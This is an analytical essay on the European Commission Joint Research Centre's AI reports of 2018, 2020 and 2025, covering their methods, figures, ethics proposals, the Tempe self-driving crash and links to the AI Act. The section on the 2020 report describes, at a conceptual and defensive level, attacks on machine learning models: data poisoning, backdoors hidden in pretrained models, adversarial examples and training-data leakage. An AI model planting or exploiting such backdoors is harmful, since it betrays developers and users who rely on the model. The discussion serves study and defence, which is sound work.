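# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre on AI: its reports of 2018, 2020 and 2025

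## What the Joint Research Centre is and how its AI reports are made

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission proposes European Union law and helps to enforce it, and the JRC supplies research for that work on most subjects the EU regulates, including artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI reports include *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018), a broad survey that ranges from ethics and jobs to the energy use of data centres. A narrower 2020 report, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* by Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, examines how to make AI systems dependable and their decisions understandable, and what regulators could do about each. The 2025 *Generative AI Outlook Report*, by Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code,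 sound or video.

### A science department inside the Commission

The JRC is a directorate-general, the Commission's term for a department. It began under the Euratom Treaty, which governs European cooperation on nuclear energy, and still has nuclear expertise. Its scientists now advise on almost all EU policy areas, according to the European Commission's official profile of the department, *Joint Research Centre*. Almost 3,000 people work at its six sites in five member states, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Organisation*. Bernard Magenhann has been Director-General since 2025, and the responsible Commissioner is Ekaterina Zaharieva, whose portfolio is startups, research and innovation. A Board of Governors, made up of senior representatives of the member states, advises on strategy and on scientific and financial management.

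The JRC printed the same notice at the front of the 2018 and 2020 reports. It says that the scientific output "does not imply a policy position of the European Commission", and that neither the Commission nor anyone acting for it is responsible for what readers do with the text. Another JRC report on AI, from 2025, says instead that its contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission". This wording is slightly looser, since it allows that the contents may match the Commission's position, but the practical meaning is the same. When Hamon and two colleagues recommend standard methods for assessing the robustness of AI models, they are giving advice as scientists, and the Commission did not commit itself to that advice by publishing it. The Commission sets out its own position in Communications, White Papers and legislative proposals.

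The JRC created no rule or commitment by publishing the 2025 report. The title of an entry in an online policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's Joint Research Centre adopted the generative Artificial Intelligence outlook report*, could suggest otherwise, because "adopted" is normally used for official acts.

Despite the notice, the JRC is part of the Commission. Its scientists are Commission staff, and the Commission presents their reports as part of its own work. Commissioner Zaharieva was scheduled to open the launch of the 2025 report in the Berlaymont, the Commission's headquarters, with an aide to one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents on the panel. Hamon and colleagues stated that they wanted to contribute to "a sound regulatory framework for AI". In that sense they were writing for a regulator that had already decided to regulate. The Commission calls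 the JRC's advice independent, and that may well be true of individual findings. But the Commission is both the JRC's employer and its main customer, which probably influences which questions the reports cover.

### Series labels, editors and the order of names

The 2018 report belongs to the JRC's "Science for Policy report" series, which is for policymakers, and the 2020 report to its "Technical report" series, which deals with technical questions. The distinction is not very sharp, since the 2020 report is subtitled *From technical to policy solutions* and ends with recommendations to policymakers. The label doesn't affect a report's official weight, as both reports have the same disclaimer and belong to the same numbered run of EU publications, with the same serial number. The 2018 report is much longer, with fourteen chapters and about 140 pages, while the 2020 report has five chapters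 and about 35 pages.

The JRC uses "flagship" as a publicity term, not as the name of a series, so the word shows how much attention the JRC wanted for a report, not how carefully it was written. The JRC announced the 2018 report on 4 December 2018 in a notice headed *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The notice read more like a campaign than a research summary. In it, the JRC wrote that Europe could choose "AI for society", between "AI for profit" and "AI for control". For the 2025 report, the label was applied to the launch. Güell Paule (2025), posting the invitation in *GenAI*, advertised a "flagship event" on 13 June 2025 and promised the most comprehensive analysis of generative AI to date. The JRC did not bill the 2020 report this way.

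Credit is more confusing, because the first name in a citation usually means less than a reader would expect. In many sciences the first author did most of the work. The JRC's recommended citation for the 2018 report puts the editor, Max Craglia, first and lists the other authors alphabetically, from Annoni to Vesnic Alujevic. The JRC's online catalogue moves Craglia to the end, which leaves Alessandro Annoni first only because of the alphabet. Scholars may therefore correctly cite the same book as either "Craglia" or "Annoni and colleagues".

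The recommended citation for the 2025 report also lists its authors alphabetically, starting with K. Abendroth Dias, and names the four editors (Navajas Cawood, Vespe, Kotsev and van Bavel) after the title. "Abendroth Dias and colleagues" is therefore a correct short name for the report, but the list of editors is a better guide to who led it.

The 2020 report has no editor and three authors, Ronan Hamon, Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sanchez, who are also listed alphabetically. Three names fall in alphabetical order by chance one time in six, so the order could reflect their contributions or mean nothing. The JRC does not always list authors alphabetically. *Unpacking the path to trust and excellence*, a policy brief by Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues (2026), lists its nine authors in a different order.

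JRC staff do most of the writing. Eighteen of the twenty main contributors to the 2018 report worked at the JRC, and an editorial board of seven outside experts commented on the text.

### The policy the reports were meant to inform

The European Commission launched its AI strategy on 25 April 2018 and presented a Coordinated Plan with the member states on 7 December. In the same year it appointed a High-Level Expert Group, an independent panel from universities and industry. The group's 2019 guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

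1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. environmental and societal well-being
7. accountability

A White Paper with options for regulation followed in February 2020, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest systems it permits. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

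The timing of the reports looks deliberate given these dates. The JRC published the 2018 report in the same week as the Coordinated Plan, and the 2020 report on 13 January 2020, about a month before the White Paper. The timing alone doesn't show that anyone in the Commission acted on them. Rodriguez Müller and colleagues divide EU policy on AI into phases of exploration, transition and maturation. The 2018 and 2020 reports both belong to the exploration phase, when the EU had no AI law and the scientists could freely discuss what one should contain. By the time the generative AI report came out in June 2025, the Act had been in force for ten months, and the Commission was already regulating some of the technology the report covered.

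### AI Watch and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

Between the reports, the JRC did a lot of less visible work on AI. The longest-running project was AI Watch, an observatory that the Commission launched in December 2018 and the JRC developed with DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It ran until 2022, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch*. Its staff tracked the EU's industrial and research capacity in AI, member states' policies, and the uptake and effects of AI. They compared national AI strategies, estimated investment and studied how public administrations used AI. Their interactive dashboards are still online, but the data hasn't been updated since 2020, so the figures describe Europe well before ChatGPT.

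AI was also spreading through the rest of the JRC in those years. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC*, by Nativi, Anastasakis and colleagues, collects the contributions to an internal workshop held in July 2019 at Ispra, the JRC's site in northern Italy. It has more than sixty authors, including all three people who wrote the 2020 report. The research talks at the workshop lasted five minutes each.

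The JRC says its work did a lot to shape the AI Act. In its year-by-year history of that work, AI Watch credits the centre with an "instrumental role" in the Act's terminology and risk classification. The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) adds that its scientists contributed expertise at critical stages of the negotiations. Both accounts come from the JRC itself, which is a reason to discount them somewhat. The claim about terminology is still plausible, because a law on AI has to define what counts as AI, and in 2020 the JRC had published an operational definition with a taxonomy and a list of keywords for the field.

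The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) brings the JRC closer to enforcement. The Commission launched it in April 2023 to support the Digital Services Act, which has put duties on online platforms since November 2022. The Commission directly supervises platforms and search engines that reach more than 10% of the EU population, about 45 million people, according to AI Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*. These companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks from the algorithms that rank and recommend content. ECAT's staff inspect and test those algorithms for the Commission and do longer-term research on their effects on society. The Commission makes the decisions, but examining a company's ranking system for a regulator gives a scientist more direct influence than writing a survey.

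The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is part of the JRC, and its head of unit is Alberto Pena Fernández, according to its page *About ECAT* (2026), dated 31 August. The AI Watch website lists Emilia Gómez, a co-author of the 2018 report, as a team leader in the same unit. In 2025 the JRC launched AI Watch's successor, the Scientific AI Hub, which brings together results from several of the JRC's scientific teams and evaluates AI models for use in scientific research. Michele Vespe, an editor of the 2025 report, headed the JRC's Digital Economy Unit when that report came out.

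### Machine learning, black boxes, robustness and explainability

All three reports rely on a few technical ideas, and a spam filter is enough to introduce them.

A programmer could write a spam filter by hand as a list of rules, such as blocking any message that contains certain phrases. In machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages, marks each one as spam or not, and fits a mathematical model that predicts the right mark for new messages. This is supervised learning, which Hamon and colleagues described in 2020 as the predominant kind. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no marks and the model groups them by similarity. In reinforcement learning, a program tries sequences of actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, uses neural networks with many layers and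 can be used for all three.

Nobody writes down the rules that a deep network follows. They are spread over a very large number of numerical settings, and even the developers of a spam filter built this way cannot simply read off why it blocked a particular message. In 2018 the Joint Research Centre described this black-box problem as one in which people have access to the inputs and outputs but do not fully understand what happens in between. The problem matters because a model picks up correlations, which may have little to do with what its makers care about. If most of the spam in the training set happened to arrive at night, the filter may hold back a legitimate message sent at three in the morning.

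Robustness is a system's capacity to keep working correctly on unusual inputs and under deliberate attack. The night-time message is an unusual input sent without harmful intent. An attacker, by contrast, looks for the filter's weak points. One method is the adversarial example, an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives the wrong answer. A spammer might change a few characters until the message gets through. Another method is data poisoning, in which the attacker plants false data in the training set, for instance by getting a lot of spam marked as legitimate before the model learns from it.

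Explainability is the degree to which people can account for a system's decisions in terms they understand. It matters far more when a bank uses a model to refuse a loan than when a similar model filters spam. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over such decisions when they are fully automated, including the right to contest them, which is hard to do if no one can explain the decision. Explainability also helps with robustness. Hamon and colleagues treat understanding how a system works as a standard way of making sure that it is reliable. Research by JRC staff in 2023, which AI Watch summarises, found that the AI Act does not require explainable AI as such, although explanation methods can support the human oversight and transparency that it does require.

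## The 2018 report: Artificial Intelligence, a European Perspective

Massimo (Max) Craglia edited *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* and is one of its twenty authors. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) did not say who wrote which chapter, but the notes and references contain some strong hints. Claudio Feijóo of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid had written the study behind the chapter on China. Ilkka Tuomi, the other main contributor from outside the JRC, wrote a separate JRC report on AI and education in the same year. Bertin Martens, an economist who had published on online platforms, co-wrote the paper behind the chapter on data. Emilia Gómez, a specialist in the computer analysis of music, worked on HUMAINT, a JRC project on how machine intelligence affects human behaviour. Henrik Junklewitz and Ignacio Sanchez, who wrote the 2020 report with one other person, probably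 had a large part in the chapter on cybersecurity.

The book has two parts. The first introduces AI, compares the EU with its competitors and describes European strategies. It also has a chapter on China, on the grounds that Europeans knew much less about it than about the United States. The second part covers AI from eight angles: ethics, law, education, economics, cybersecurity, energy use, data and the resilience of society. The book leaves the uses of AI in particular industries for another report.

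*Artificial Intelligence, a European Perspective* argues that AI, for the EU, is "not so much a question of winning or losing a race" as of using it in a way that is human-centred, ethical and secure. The Joint Research Centre wanted public bodies, local firms, universities and residents to pool their data and build AI for local needs. Digital Innovation Hubs, which help small companies and public administrations adopt new technology, would coordinate this. The Centre also wanted Europe to invest in computing close to the sensors and phones that produce data, partly because data centres already used between 1.5% and 1.8% of the EU's electricity.

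This message suits a region that isn't in the lead, and the report does not quite keep to it. It ends by urging Europe to act fast, and most of the statistics in its first part are rankings. Its chapters also differ on who is competing. The introduction describes a contest largely between the USA and China, the third chapter counts Europe as one of three leaders, and the chapter on data calls Europe "notably absent". These descriptions can all be true, since Europe had thousands of organisations working on AI but no internet company on the scale of Google or Alibaba. The headline count alone therefore gives too favourable a picture of Europe's position.

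### How the JRC counted AI players

There were no official statistics on AI in 2018, because nobody had agreed on what should count as AI. The Joint Research Centre instead used a method that Giuditta De Prato, one of the authors, had published with colleagues that year for mapping new technologies. It has four steps:

1. Compile a dictionary of technical keywords for AI.
2. Search for them in more than twenty sources, including patents, scientific papers, conference proceedings, EU research projects, company registers and databases of start-ups.
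3. Match the records across sources and count as an "AI player" any company, university or research centre that does AI research, makes or sells AI products, or provides AI services, even as a sideline.
4. Link players that work on the same projects, share a location or use similar technology, and analyse the resulting network to find out who is central and how information spreads.

The fourth step is the most sophisticated, but almost all of the published results are counts from the first three.

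The head count covers who was active in AI but doesn't measure how much they achieved. A two-person start-up adds as much to the total as Alphabet, Google's parent company, which spent 13.9 billion dollars on research and development in 2017. A company can also be counted because it describes itself as an AI business in a register, whether or not it builds any AI. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged that it used only research material published in English, which probably leads to an undercount in China and other countries where scientists publish a lot in their own language. The team still believed its database was the most accurate and comprehensive in the field, and it may have been right, since the alternatives were weak.

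### Europe's place in the count

The Joint Research Centre found about 35,000 players for the years 2009 to 2018. Around 16,000 had taken part in at least one research or innovation activity, and the other 19,000 were purely industrial. The three largest regions compare as follows:

| Measure | USA | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI players | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Share of research players | 13% | about 25% | 42% |
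| Share of purely industrial players | 41% | about 25% | 7% |
| Share of firms receiving venture capital | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Players per billion euros of GDP | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Relative to the size of its economy, the EU had as many AI players as the USA. Israel, with 2.45 players per billion euros, and Singapore, with 1.63, had much higher ratios than both.

The label "research player" is misleading here because it covers any organisation with at least one research or innovation activity, including companies. A firm that files a patent is therefore counted as a research player instead of an industrial one. This probably explains much of China's unusual profile, since 57% of the world's AI patent applicants were Chinese. The figures are as consistent with China having many businesses that file patents as with the Joint Research Centre's interpretation, which was that the country had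 many researchers and few businesses.

The authors also wrote that the USA had about three times as many industrial players as research players, and China about six times as many research players as industrial ones. They seem to have divided one world share by another: 41% by 13% for the USA, and 42% by 7% for China. This doesn't give a ratio of players, because the two percentages refer to totals of different sizes. The correct calculation, which the Joint Research Centre did not print, applies each share to its own total:

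- USA: 41% of 19,000 is about 7,800 industrial players, and 13% of 16,000 is about 2,100 research players. The ratio is about 3.7.
- China: 42% of 16,000 is about 6,700 research players, and 7% of 19,000 is about 1,300 industrial players. The ratio is about 5.

These numbers add up to 28% and 23% of all players, which match the shares in the table. The error is not large and doesn't change the overall picture, but the wrong ratios also appear in the executive summary, where most readers would have seen them.

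Brexit makes a bigger difference. The UK had about a quarter of the EU's players, more than any other member state, and Germany came next with about 15%. Without the UK, the EU's share of the world total falls from 25% to about 19%, clearly behind China. This share is also calculated from the Joint Research Centre's figures and is not given in the book. The British had voted to leave more than two years before the book came out, so a second set of figures for the remaining 27 countries would have been useful. The claim that each of the three regions had about a quarter of the players was out of date once the UK left in early 2020.

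The report gives two different descriptions of the figure behind its claim about research quality. In the executive summary, the Joint Research Centre credits Europe with more than 30% of AI papers published in top scientific journals, just behind the USA's 33%. In the third chapter, the 30% refers to papers submitted to top international conferences. The chapter's version is more relevant because conferences matter more than journals in much of AI research. But leading conferences reject most submissions, so a share of submissions indicates something about activity and rather little about quality. The UK's contribution to the 30% is also unknown.

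The business figures contain similar slips. China's 57% is a share of patent applicants, but the summary gives it as a share of patents. The American 37% is a share of the firms that received venture capital, though a reader of the summary could easily take it for a share of the money. The Joint Research Centre names robotics as one of Europe's strengths, but the four technical topics on which it compared the regions were machine learning, connected vehicles, language and speech, and face recognition. Its main evidence on robotics is in the chapter on education, where 81% of the AI-related university programmes it found in the EU were about robots. That survey also covered only English-language web pages.

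Artificial Intelligence, a European Perspective relied less on counting when it assessed China. It described a 2017 state plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and called the goal ambitious but achievable because government, companies and the military cooperated closely and consumers were willing to try new services. The obstacles it identified were the slow uptake of AI in traditional industries and a shortage of people who understood both AI and the field they applied it to. The Joint Research Centre also thought that China's lack of room for criticism of AI could lead to untrustworthy systems. This argument makes public criticism a technical advantage as well as a political one, but the report offered no evidence for it.

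### Black boxes and fairness

*Artificial Intelligence, a European Perspective* discussed risk in several chapters. It began with the black-box problem, described as a major drawback of machine learning because it limits scientific understanding, makes it harder to recover from adversarial examples, and complicates human supervision. The report called for tests in realistic settings and for developers to learn how to run them.

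The 2018 report also notes that there are many mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm, and that they conflict. Suppose a court uses a model to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will do so. The model flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By both measures it treats the groups alike. But it also wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20%), compared with 4 of 80 in group B (5%), so such a person is four times as likely to be flagged in group A.

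The Joint Research Centre concluded that such criteria always harm one group of stakeholders and benefit another. That is too strong, because the conflict in this example disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate. But someone still has to decide which kind of fairness matters most in a given use, and more data won't settle it. The Joint Research Centre added that the criteria can reveal discrimination but not its cause, which is usually in the training data, its labels or the way people developed the system.

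### The ethics chapter and two proposed rights

The report's chapter on ethics separated harms to individuals from harms to society. The harms to individuals concerned autonomy, identity, dignity and privacy. For example, people may not know whether they are talking to a machine, and household devices may send data to their manufacturers without the owner's knowledge. The harms to society included discrimination, unclear responsibility, mass surveillance and damage to democracy. The chapter mentioned Cambridge Analytica's political use of personal data in the 2016 US election, and correctly predicted that deepfakes (false video and sound made with AI) would become a problem very soon.

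The chapter ends by proposing a right to meaningful human contact, under which people could refuse to let a robot care for them, and a right to refuse being "profiled, tracked, measured, analysed, coached or manipulated". The Joint Research Centre called both rights new, but took them from earlier texts by the European Parliament, the Council of Europe and the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society.

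The right to human contact is fairly clear, though it would be expensive. A care home that uses robots because it can't find staff would still have to find them for anyone who objected. The right to refuse profiling is much harder to make sense of. It would apply earlier than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, to the collection and analysis of data, however the results were used. It would be unworkable without exceptions. For example, the chapter on EU policy lists the detection of tax fraud among the planned public uses of AI, and tax evaders could opt out of it. The report does not discuss exceptions or say who would enforce either right. The AI Act, six years later, contained neither right in this general form, although it bans some manipulative systems and social scoring.

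A less prominent passage in the legal chapter is closer to what the EU eventually did. The Joint Research Centre wrote that no AI product can be completely safe, so one approach is to rate each identified risk by its probability and severity and define an acceptable level. Developers would then have to meet stricter quality requirements for the more critical parts of a system, and add human control where the remaining risk was too high. The AI Act's risk levels follow the same logic, but engineers in other fields had worked this way for decades, so the resemblance doesn't show that the Act's drafters got the idea from this chapter.

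### Jobs and cyberattacks

On employment, the Joint Research Centre found that neither theory nor evidence was conclusive. It used a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which machines take over some tasks, reducing the demand for workers, while new technology also creates tasks that only people can do, raising it. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the data were mixed. In the USA, the loss of old tasks had outpaced the growth of new ones. A study of the EU for 1999 to 2010 found a net gain in jobs, but the gain was half as large if the profits from new technology did not flow back into demand for products.

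*Artificial Intelligence, a European Perspective* criticises forecasts of mass unemployment. Published estimates of the share of jobs at high risk ranged from 9% to almost 50%, depending largely on whether researchers looked at whole occupations or at the tasks within them. The Joint Research Centre called such studies alarmist because they count the jobs that machines could take and ignore the ones that might appear. This is a fair criticism, but the reassuring evidence was no better. The Centre admitted that the historical data came from before AI was in wide use. Studies of industrial robots were not much help either, because a robot does one task at a time, while any number of people can use the same program at once. Nobody knew, therefore, whether AI would cause mass unemployment. The Centre was more confident about inequality, and expected AI to widen the gap between high and low earners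 and between regions unless governments acted.

In cybersecurity, AI is both a tool and a target. Defenders can use it to detect intrusions and malicious software, and criminals can use it for faster attacks, convincing fakes and automated deception. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, including data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the 2020 report covers in much more detail. The Joint Research Centre recommended public research into attack methods as well as defences, because designing a defence requires knowing how an attack might work. The 2018 report mentions AI safety as a research field only in this chapter, and only in passing, describing it as the design of AI systems that are safe from the start.

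### General AI in two sentences

All the risks above come from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The 2018 report covers general AI in two sentences at the end of a section on social robots. It says that general AI would involve the development of consciousness and is many years away, as private-sector experts agree that it will not arrive for several decades. It cites the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the Obama White House, for this.

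The reasoning is weak, mainly because it refers to consciousness. General AI normally means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Whether it would also have experiences is a separate question, and a machine could run a company or design a weapon without anyone knowing the answer. In the cover letter to its report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote only about capability, saying that machines with broad intelligence at or above the human level were "very unlikely" within 20 years. A forecast about capability can't support a claim about consciousness. By joining the two, the JRC made general AI sound more remote and mysterious than the council had.

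"Very unlikely" before 2036 also differs from "many years away". The American wording leaves open a small chance of an enormous change fairly soon, which is normally a reason to prepare, while the JRC's wording gives no such reason. The JRC's evidence was a two-year-old, secondhand report of expert opinion, in a field whose major breakthroughs the JRC itself dated to the previous six or seven years. Many experts in 2018 would have agreed with the JRC, but its forecast looks much less safe in late 2026.

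The subject comes up again in the chapter on economics, which discusses what would happen if AI took over all the work of producing new ideas. In some models, economic growth then becomes infinite within a finite time. Economists call this a singularity, and in a footnote the Joint Research Centre describes it as machines that improve themselves until they overtake human intelligence, "with catastrophic consequences". The chapter's only response is that physical constraints would get in the way, but the machines could still be dangerous even if those constraints kept growth finite. It is strange to put a possible catastrophe in a footnote to a chapter on productivity, without estimating its likelihood or linking it to the chapters on safety and law.

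### Reception at launch

Early coverage mostly repeated the JRC's message. In *The future of European AI is being written now*, Interreg Central Europe, an EU programme for regional cooperation, repeated the call for Europe to shape its own AI future almost word for word. The innovation website Urenio Watch reprinted the JRC's abstract on 21 December 2018.

LINO's *AI 'made in Europe'*, a news item from a Lithuanian research liaison office, attributed the "AI for profit" and "AI for control" models to Europe's main competitors, the USA and China, although the Joint Research Centre's launch notice had not said whose models they were. It also stated that the Commission's Coordinated Plan reflected the report's emphasis on security and ethics by design. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the plan. The Commission was already working on the plan while the JRC was writing, and the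 report's chapter on EU policy summarised the plan's priorities, so the plan could easily have influenced the report instead.

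## The 2020 report on robustness and explainability

*Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of the cybersecurity chapter of the 2018 report. All three of its authors except Ronan Hamon had worked on that report. Unlike that report, it does not cover jobs or China. It deals only with machine learning because, in the authors' view, that covers the vast majority of AI.

Hamon and colleagues saw a gap between what researchers could offer and what the public could reasonably expect of AI. They reviewed the research on transparency, reliability and data protection, and considered what a regulator could demand with the techniques available. They did no experiments, so the report's quality depends on their judgement of other people's work. That judgement is mostly sound on technical matters but weaker on how people and machines work together.

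### Three levels of transparency

A company that calls its AI system transparent could mean several things. Hamon and colleagues separate three levels:

- **Implementation:** outsiders can see which operations the model performs and the values of its parameters. Most open-source models reach this level.
- **Specification:** outsiders also know the model's purpose, training data, training procedure and performance, well enough to rebuild it from scratch. Research papers usually manage part of this.
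- **Interpretability:** people understand why the model turns a given input into a given output, and can show that it does what its makers intended. AI systems in 2020 generally did not reach this level.

Publishing a model's parameters therefore doesn't explain the model. If a bank released every number in its credit model, a customer who had been refused a loan still wouldn't know why.

Developers can make a system interpretable either by building a model simple enough for people to follow or by training a black box and explaining it afterwards. One way to explain a black box is to give it many chosen inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs. Another is to highlight the part of a picture that mattered most, such as the squirrel's head in a photo that the model correctly labelled "squirrel". These explanations come from statistical tools, which make errors of their own, so an explanation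 can be clear and plausible but still wrong.

Many researchers believed that simple models were less accurate than complex ones. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argued that a simple model with well-chosen inputs could often do as well. Hamon and colleagues left the question open, which was fair in 2020, but the answer matters for regulation. If simple models are just as good at judging loan applications, a regulator could ban black boxes there with little loss of accuracy. The same ban would lose far more accuracy in image recognition or translation, where no simple model comes close.

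### The scholarship that depends on other people's marks

In an invented example from the report, a university uses AI to award scholarships on the basis of last year's marks, and the system also considers the standard of each applicant's class. It turns down student A and lists three changes, any one of which would have reversed the decision. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Student A would have needed one of the following:

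1. an overall average above 14 (A has 12.6)
2. a mathematics mark above 11 (A has 12) and a class average in physics below 11 (the class has 13)
3. a physics mark above the class average (A has 11 and the class has 12.6)

The class average in physics is 13 in one line and 12.6 in another, presumably by mistake, but this doesn't affect the point.

Student A can work towards the overall average next year. In the second option, A's mathematics mark is already high enough. The only obstacle is the class average in physics, and A has no control over the other students' marks. The third option also depends partly on the class, since the target rises if everyone else improves.

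This output is perfectly interpretable, since anyone can read it and check the numbers. It is still a poor explanation, because it doesn't tell A why the university counts other people's marks, or why the same results would have won a scholarship in a weaker class. It would be more useful in an appeal, because A now knows that the decision depended on something outside A's control.

Much later in the report, Hamon and colleagues warn in general terms that an interpretable output may not be an adequate explanation in medicine or law, though they do not draw this lesson from the example. An engineer, a certification body and the person affected also need different explanations of the same decision.

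### Attacks on models and their data

The report lists three vulnerabilities of machine learning: data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. An attacker can poison a model without access to the victim's own training data. Large models are so expensive to train that many developers start from one that somebody else has trained. The supplier may have hidden a backdoor in it, which is a behaviour that only the attacker knows how to trigger.

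Hamon and colleagues illustrate adversarial examples with a photo of a school bus that a standard classifier labels correctly. After a change to the pixels that a person can hardly see, the classifier mislabels the photo with high confidence. Keeping a model secret gives little protection, because attackers can approximate it by studying its outputs, and an input that fools one model often fools another. The vaguest category, "model flaws", covers known mathematical weaknesses of particular types of model, such as sensitivity to noise, and overlaps with adversarial examples.

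The report discusses leaks of training data separately. Models sometimes memorise data they should only generalise from, and researchers had recovered credit card numbers from a text-completion model. Developers can add noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model (differential privacy). They can also train one model across several organisations without pooling the data (federated learning), or compute on encrypted data. Noise tends to reduce accuracy, federated learning can still leak some information, and computing on encrypted data was very slow.

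### Defences and the limits of proof

Developers can clean the training data, train the model on known adversarial examples, and test it under difficult conditions. One test set, ImageNet-C, adds simulated snow, fog and blur to ordinary pictures. Hamon and colleagues drew on medical research for their advice to test a model on data from a different time and place, and to include ambiguous cases as well as obvious ones.

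None of this gives a guarantee. The report describes distillation, a training method that made models less sensitive to adversarial examples. Other researchers broke the defence, someone improved it, and the authors expected this cycle to continue, as it has for decades in ordinary cybersecurity.

Formal verification is more ambitious because it uses mathematical proof. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a small distance *ε*, the aim is to prove that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x′* within *ε* of *x*. Such a proof covers more variations than anyone could test, but only those near *x*, and nobody can list every input that matters. A company might prove that its virus scanner catches all small variations of the malicious files it has, but the proof would not cover entirely new kinds of files.

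In 2020, verification methods also could not cope with large networks. Proofs are straightforward when a model only adds and multiplies by fixed amounts, but neural networks also contain non-linear steps, which verification tools have to approximate. By 2025 the best tools, such as alpha-beta-CROWN, could verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters against very small changes to their inputs. The largest language models have around a trillion parameters, and it is hard even to state the property one would want to prove about a chatbot.

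Progress on conventional software has been much faster. Anthropic (2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs could make the code around a neural network safer, but they would not show that the network gives the right answers.

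### What happened in Arizona

The report's main real-world example is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her. Hamon and colleagues took their account from the *Vehicle Automation Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash. Their sequence of events is correct except for an error of a tenth of a second. The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and did not recognise that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

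The JRC presented this as a failure of recognition, but the NTSB described other problems too. The car's radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. Once it recognised the emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. It then began to slow the car gently, because it was designed not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable. These were engineers' design decisions, not patterns a model had learned from data. Uber later changed these and other parts of the software, and reported that in a simulation the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

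The JRC noted that the car's operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but did not say what she had been doing until then. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adopted eight weeks before the JRC published its report, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little effort to keep them alert. It named the pedestrian's impaired state and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as further factors.

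Hamon and colleagues recommend that human supervision remain the default for critical uses where no safe technical solution exists. The car in Tempe had a human supervisor, but the operator was distracted. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Hamon and colleagues needed to explain how a regulator should deal with that.

### Four recommendations and the AI Act

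Each of the report's four recommendations has a rough counterpart in the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer".

| Recommendation in 2020 | Nearest provision | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments modelled on those in the GDPR | Article 27 | Some deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights |
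| Standard tests of robustness | Article 15 | High-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure, but technical standards supply the detail |
| Published information on known vulnerabilities and remedies | Article 15 | Developers must guard against listed types of attack, with no public catalogue |
| Explainability by design | Articles 13 and 86 | Deployers must be able to interpret the output, and affected people can ask for an explanation |

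The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

The AI Act requires impact assessments in a much narrower range of cases than the report proposed. Hamon and colleagues wanted one for any automated system that could harm people's rights or interests, including machines that navigate public spaces by computer vision. Article 27 requires one mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover self-driving cars, because the EU regulates vehicles mostly through separate safety rules.

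In its recommendation on vulnerabilities, the report suggested a catalogue like ATT&CK, a public list of hackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Later in 2020, MITRE and several companies published a version of ATT&CK for machine learning.

The Act and the report differ most on explanations. Under Article 13, the deployer must be able to understand the system well enough to use it properly. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask what part the AI system played in it and what the decision's main elements were. If the university's scholarship system counted as high-risk, student A could use Article 86 to ask how much the class average had mattered. The deployer could answer without examining the model's inner workings, so this right falls short of explainability by design. That may be for the best, because Hamon and colleagues expected too much of explanations. They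 wrote that a sound explanation guarantees that a model relies on real causes and not on chance correlations, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that explanation methods can be wrong.

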